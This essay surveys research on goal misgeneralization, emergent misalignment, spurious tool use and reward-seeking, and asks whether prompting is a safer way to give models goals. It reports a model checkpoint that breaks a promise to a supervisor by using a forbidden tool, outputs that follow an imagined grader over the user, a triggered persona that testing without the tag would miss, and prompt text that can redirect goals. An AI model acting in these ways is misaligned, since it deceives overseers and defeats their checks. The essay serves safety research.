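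Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples don't show how common it is. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, took a more systematic approach, using over 100 sequences of training tasks and over 250 unfamiliar environments. They report that salient features play an important role in goal generalization, much as feature preferences affect what language models learn from ambiguous examples.

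### Gopher's needless questions

One of Shah and colleagues' examples uses a prompt and no reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten demonstration dialogues about evaluating expressions such as $x + y - 3$. Every expression had two unknowns, and the model asked the user for their values before giving the answer. The test expressions had zero to three unknowns.

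Gopher generalized correctly to expressions with one and three unknowns, but it still asked a question when there were none. Given 6 + 2, it asked the user what 6 was and answered 8 only after the user replied. All ten demonstrations fit both "ask for each unknown value" and "ask at least one question before answering". Shah and colleagues describe the second as the misgeneralized goal.

Gopher learned something more flexible than a fixed script, since it adjusted the number of questions when there were one or three unknowns, whereas a strict copy of the dialogues would always contain two. A simple rule about how the dialogue begins would still explain the error, however. To call this a goal in a stronger sense, we would want evidence that Gopher would find other ways to ask its question if something prevented the usual one, and a single pointless question doesn't provide that. The example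 therefore fits Shah and colleagues' behavioural definition, but it is closer to a shortcut than the behaviour of the agent that followed the wrong bot.

It also counts against premise 2, that a handful of demonstrations is too little to teach a shortcut. The prompt included an instruction to give the value of the expression once all the variables were known, which ruled out needless questions, but Gopher followed the pattern in the demonstrations instead. Instructions about which feature to use also barely helped the base version of GPT-3.

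### A persona from ten facts

A prompt can also change behaviour that does not appear in its examples. In a winter 2026 project for the MATS research programme, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B questions and answers about Hitler's life, such as a first-person statement about being born in Austria near the German border. The facts were all true and harmless, and covered topics like daily habits and favourite music.

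The researchers varied the number of facts and asked the model ten questions, each 20 times in separate conversations. Five questions were about the model's identity, such as its name and birthplace. The other five were unrelated to the facts, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the identity answers matched Hitler and scored the unrelated answers from 0 to 100 for alignment, which is roughly how well they fit human values.

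With about six facts, half of Llama's identity answers matched Hitler, and with 15 facts nearly all did. Its alignment score fell from about 92 to 53 with around ten facts, and to between 20 and 30 with 32 facts. The change was slow at first and then rapid. Bigelow and colleagues' formula for how evidence adds up in a prompt fitted it well. The effect was smaller on a broader set of 38 questions, where alignment fell from about 91 to 74. GPT-4.1 took on the identity in about 90% of answers, but its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80.

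Berczi and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 of these facts to compare fine-tuning with prompting. The model identified as Hitler in 71% of answers after two passes through the data and 99% after five, so the two methods had similar effects on identity. The effects of fine-tuning were harder to undo, since a prompted persona disappears with the prompt. Adding examples in which the fine-tuned model answered as an ordinary AI assistant recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two passes of fine-tuning but only 14% after five.

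Prompting with some kinds of data produced essentially no change of persona, even when the prompt held as many as 90 examples. These examples were about German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names, and all came from earlier work on fine-tuning. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a prompt can bring out a persona only if the pretraining text represents it well. On this view, the facts in the prompt select a persona the model already has, much as prior preference decides between two rules that fit the same demonstrations.

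It is doubtful that Llama acquired a new goal. First-person answers about someone's life look like a request to play that person, so answering in character is a sensible guess about what the user wants. Some of Llama's answers showed awareness that it was imitating someone. The questions were about opinions and wishes, and the answers are weak evidence of what a model would do if it could act. Still, ten facts that contained nothing about ethics or politics changed far more than the behaviour they demonstrated.

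### Similarity to the training data

Fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data, such as insecure code, can also make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and a popular explanation is that the model takes on an evil persona. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization from the training data and that researchers can predict where it will appear.

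They recorded each original model's internal activity on the fine-tuning prompts and on 822 test prompts, then measured how far the activity for each test prompt was from the average for the fine-tuning prompts. GPT-5.4 scored how evil the fine-tuned models' answers were. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, answers tended to be more evil when the test prompt was closer to the fine-tuning data. The correlation between distance and score averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

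The correlation overstates how predictable a single answer is, because Li and colleagues calculated it from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and chose the network layer where it was strongest. But they also found that rewriting harmful advice as code, or insecure code as advice, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average, even though the content stayed the same.

Using 2,000 less selective test prompts, they then compared fine-tuning on insecure code with two kinds of prompt. One told the model to be evil, and the other contained eight demonstrations of evil answers. For the same four models, the table gives the correlation between distance and evil score, and the average evil score out of 100.

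| Method | Average correlation | Range across models | Average evil score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.7 | −0.9 to −0.6 | 27.7 |
| Instruction to be evil | −0.1 | −0.7 to 0.7 | 49.9 |
| Eight evil demonstrations | 0.4 | 0.0 to 0.8 | 17.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a complete switch to an evil persona. This is reasonable for the fine-tuned models, because a complete switch should affect prompts far from the insecure code as much as those close to it. The comparison is less informative about prompting, because it measured distance from the insecure code, which the prompted models never saw. It therefore could not detect whether they generalized by similarity to their own eight demonstrations, which also covered more varied questions than the code did.

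The two studies are compatible because facts about one person's life suggest a coherent persona, which insecure code does not. A deflationary explanation doesn't reduce the harm, since fine-tuning on insecure code still produced harmful answers to ordinary questions, and eight demonstrations produced some too.

### Searching the web for no reason

Reinforcement learning can teach a shortcut that affects an agent's actions even when its final answers are right. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually call for running Python code. They added an irrelevant cue to every factual question, such as a label resembling an entry in a web index. They then tested the model by adding the same cue to mathematics problems and measuring how often it searched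 the web.

The table shows search rates, as percentages, for models trained with three different cues. The training problems come from DeepMath, and GSM8K is a separate set of school mathematics problems.

| Cue | DeepMath, with cue | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with cue | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 22.6 | 2.7 | 40.1 | 0.9 |
| Instruction about answer format | 23.4 | 1.7 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
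| "Reference" tag | 9.5 | 1.8 | 21.3 | 1.2 |

Models trained without the cues searched on at most 3.9% of the same problems, so the cues in training caused most of these searches. Final accuracy does not always reveal this behavior. With the web-index label, the model searched on 40% of the GSM8K problems but scored only 1.4 points lower than without the label. The instruction about answer format lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

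When the researchers put code-related cues on the mathematics problems instead, the model did not learn to run Python on factual questions. Yang and colleagues think this is because its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50% during training, while its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%. The meaning of the cues also mattered. Code-related cues on factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points, even though the model learned that task well.

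If the explanation is right, an agent becomes more susceptible to such shortcuts as it becomes more capable. But the evidence comes from only two kinds of task, which differ in more than how well the model learned them. The study also has no prompted comparison, although agents with memories of earlier tasks in their prompts developed similar habits.

Yang and colleagues largely removed the habit by having GPT-5 Nano judge whether each tool call was necessary and subtracting half a point of reward for each unnecessary one. The cues then raised the search rate by at most 0.3 points, and accuracy on problems with a cue improved. Developers can use this method without knowing which cue an agent relies on, as long as the judge can recognize unnecessary actions.

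### Doing what the grader wants

A more general shortcut in reinforcement learning is to work out what the grader wants. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's output. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model and one that follows their intentions can behave identically. To tell them apart, the researchers changed the model's beliefs:

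1. They wrote synthetic documents, such as news articles and academic papers, in which the grader prefers one thing and another party, such as the users, prefers the opposite.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, defines the result as

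$$\text{grader gap} = r_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - r_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $r_f$ is the percentage of outputs with some feature $f$, such as a way of writing a loop in code. $G_f$ means that the grader prefers $f$, and $D_{\neg f}$ means that the other party prefers the opposite. The gap is 100 points for a model that always follows the grader, −100 for one that always follows the other party, and 0 if the beliefs make no difference. Both copies read documents about the feature, so any general increase in how often they use it cancels out in the gap.

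The researchers fine-tuned these beliefs into the models instead of stating them in the prompt, because a model may not believe such a statement or may recognize that it is being tested. In one example, a model decided to follow the users because it thought graders would reward that.

One study examined checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's 2025 model o3, taken before any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Their choices changed little in conflicts between other parties, so they had not simply become more obedient.

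A test of honesty gave a more worrying result. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. The table shows the percentage of times it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 |

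The late checkpoint broke its promise almost as often before it had read any documents as it did once it believed that the grader rewards finishing the task, so that belief barely made it less honest. Believing that the grader rewards honesty made it far more honest. This suggests that it kept its promises for the wrong reason, because it thought doing so would score well.

The method passed two checks on models whose tendencies the researchers knew. Training a version of gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its grader gap from 33 to 86 points. On short Python tasks, models trained to please one party had their largest gaps in favour of that party. But the main finding may not hold for all reinforcement learning. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on public Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after this kind of training and did not find it.

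A large grader gap also leaves the model's ultimate goal unclear. The model might seek approval for its own sake or to avoid being retrained. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward on the current task as only one of several related goals that training might give a model.

### When more varied training doesn't help

Varied training data can often correct a misgeneralized goal. Shah and colleagues trained agents in a simple game to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields available for protection. An agent trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step games did not, because it had experienced situations where shields no longer helped.

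Reward-seeking may be harder to correct by adding environments, because a model that correctly works out what its grader rewards will score well in each new one. Højmark and colleagues therefore expect reward-seeking to grow with further training.

*Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose training covers 100 kinds of task equally. A trick that works on only one kind is rewarded on 1% of the tasks, while pleasing the grader is rewarded on all of them. With only one kind of task, the two would be rewarded equally often. In the toy model behind this proposal, enough variety allows reward-seeking to become dominant even when it is very improbable at the start. The variety required follows roughly a power law in that initial probability.

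Small experiments support part of this reasoning. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simple simulated policy that earned reward only for the quality of its actions. A trait correlated with quality became more common during training, although it earned no reward itself, and a trait correlated with poor quality became rarer. Training could not produce a trait that no action displayed. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and reports tests on different models and training pipelines. The o3 results show an increase over one run, but do not show that variety caused it.

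### From fewer shortcuts to safer goals

The argument that prompting is a safer way to give a model its goals could go like this:

1. Prompted models pick up fewer shortcuts than models trained on a task.
2. Misgeneralized goals arise in the same way as shortcuts.
3. A goal given in a prompt is therefore more likely to be the intended one than a goal trained in.
4. A prompted model pursues the goal in its prompt.
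5. Giving goals by prompt is therefore safer.

The claim about shortcuts is too general. Prompting had no overall advantage on HANS when researchers used the same models for both methods, and Gopher needed only ten demonstrations to learn to ask a needless question. Most of these experiments used demonstrations, whereas people usually state a goal in words. That is a good defense of the claim for instruction-tuned models, because a clear statement can exclude a wrong goal that fits every demonstration. Gopher asked the needless question even though its prompt contained such a statement, but Gopher is an old model.

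Shortcuts and goals are alike, but reward-seeking differs from anything HANS tests because a model can learn it only if some process scores its behaviour. Writing a goal in a prompt does not reward the model for pleasing anyone, so prompting could avoid increasing reward-seeking even if it did nothing to prevent reliance on word overlap. This is probably the best point in the argument's favour.

To show that prompted goals are more often the intended ones, researchers would have to give one model the same goal and information by both methods, then test it where that goal conflicts with likely substitutes. The experiment with GPT-4.1 comes closest. Both methods produced the same persona at similar rates, but the researchers measured the model's answers to questions, not whether it pursued a goal.

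The weakest assumption is that a prompted model pursues the goal in its prompt. Training has already shaped the model before it receives the prompt. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt described a grader that rewards even numbers. The model answered 4. The researchers picked this example for its clarity, and safety training might have prevented the response. But they also warn that such training could merely teach a model what graders reward in particular settings. If so, the model might follow its prompt only where it expects someone to check.

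Goals are easier to control in a prompt, where people can read, change or delete them, while the persona fine-tuned into GPT-4.1 became steadily harder to reverse. But this also makes it easier for anyone else who can add text to the prompt to change the goal. A filter that looks for harmful content could easily miss a few true facts about someone's childhood. Berczi and colleagues also mixed tagged facts about Hitler with untagged answers from an ordinary AI assistant. Llama took on the persona almost every time a question had the tag, but stayed closer to an ordinary assistant when it did not, so a test without the tag could have missed most of the change.
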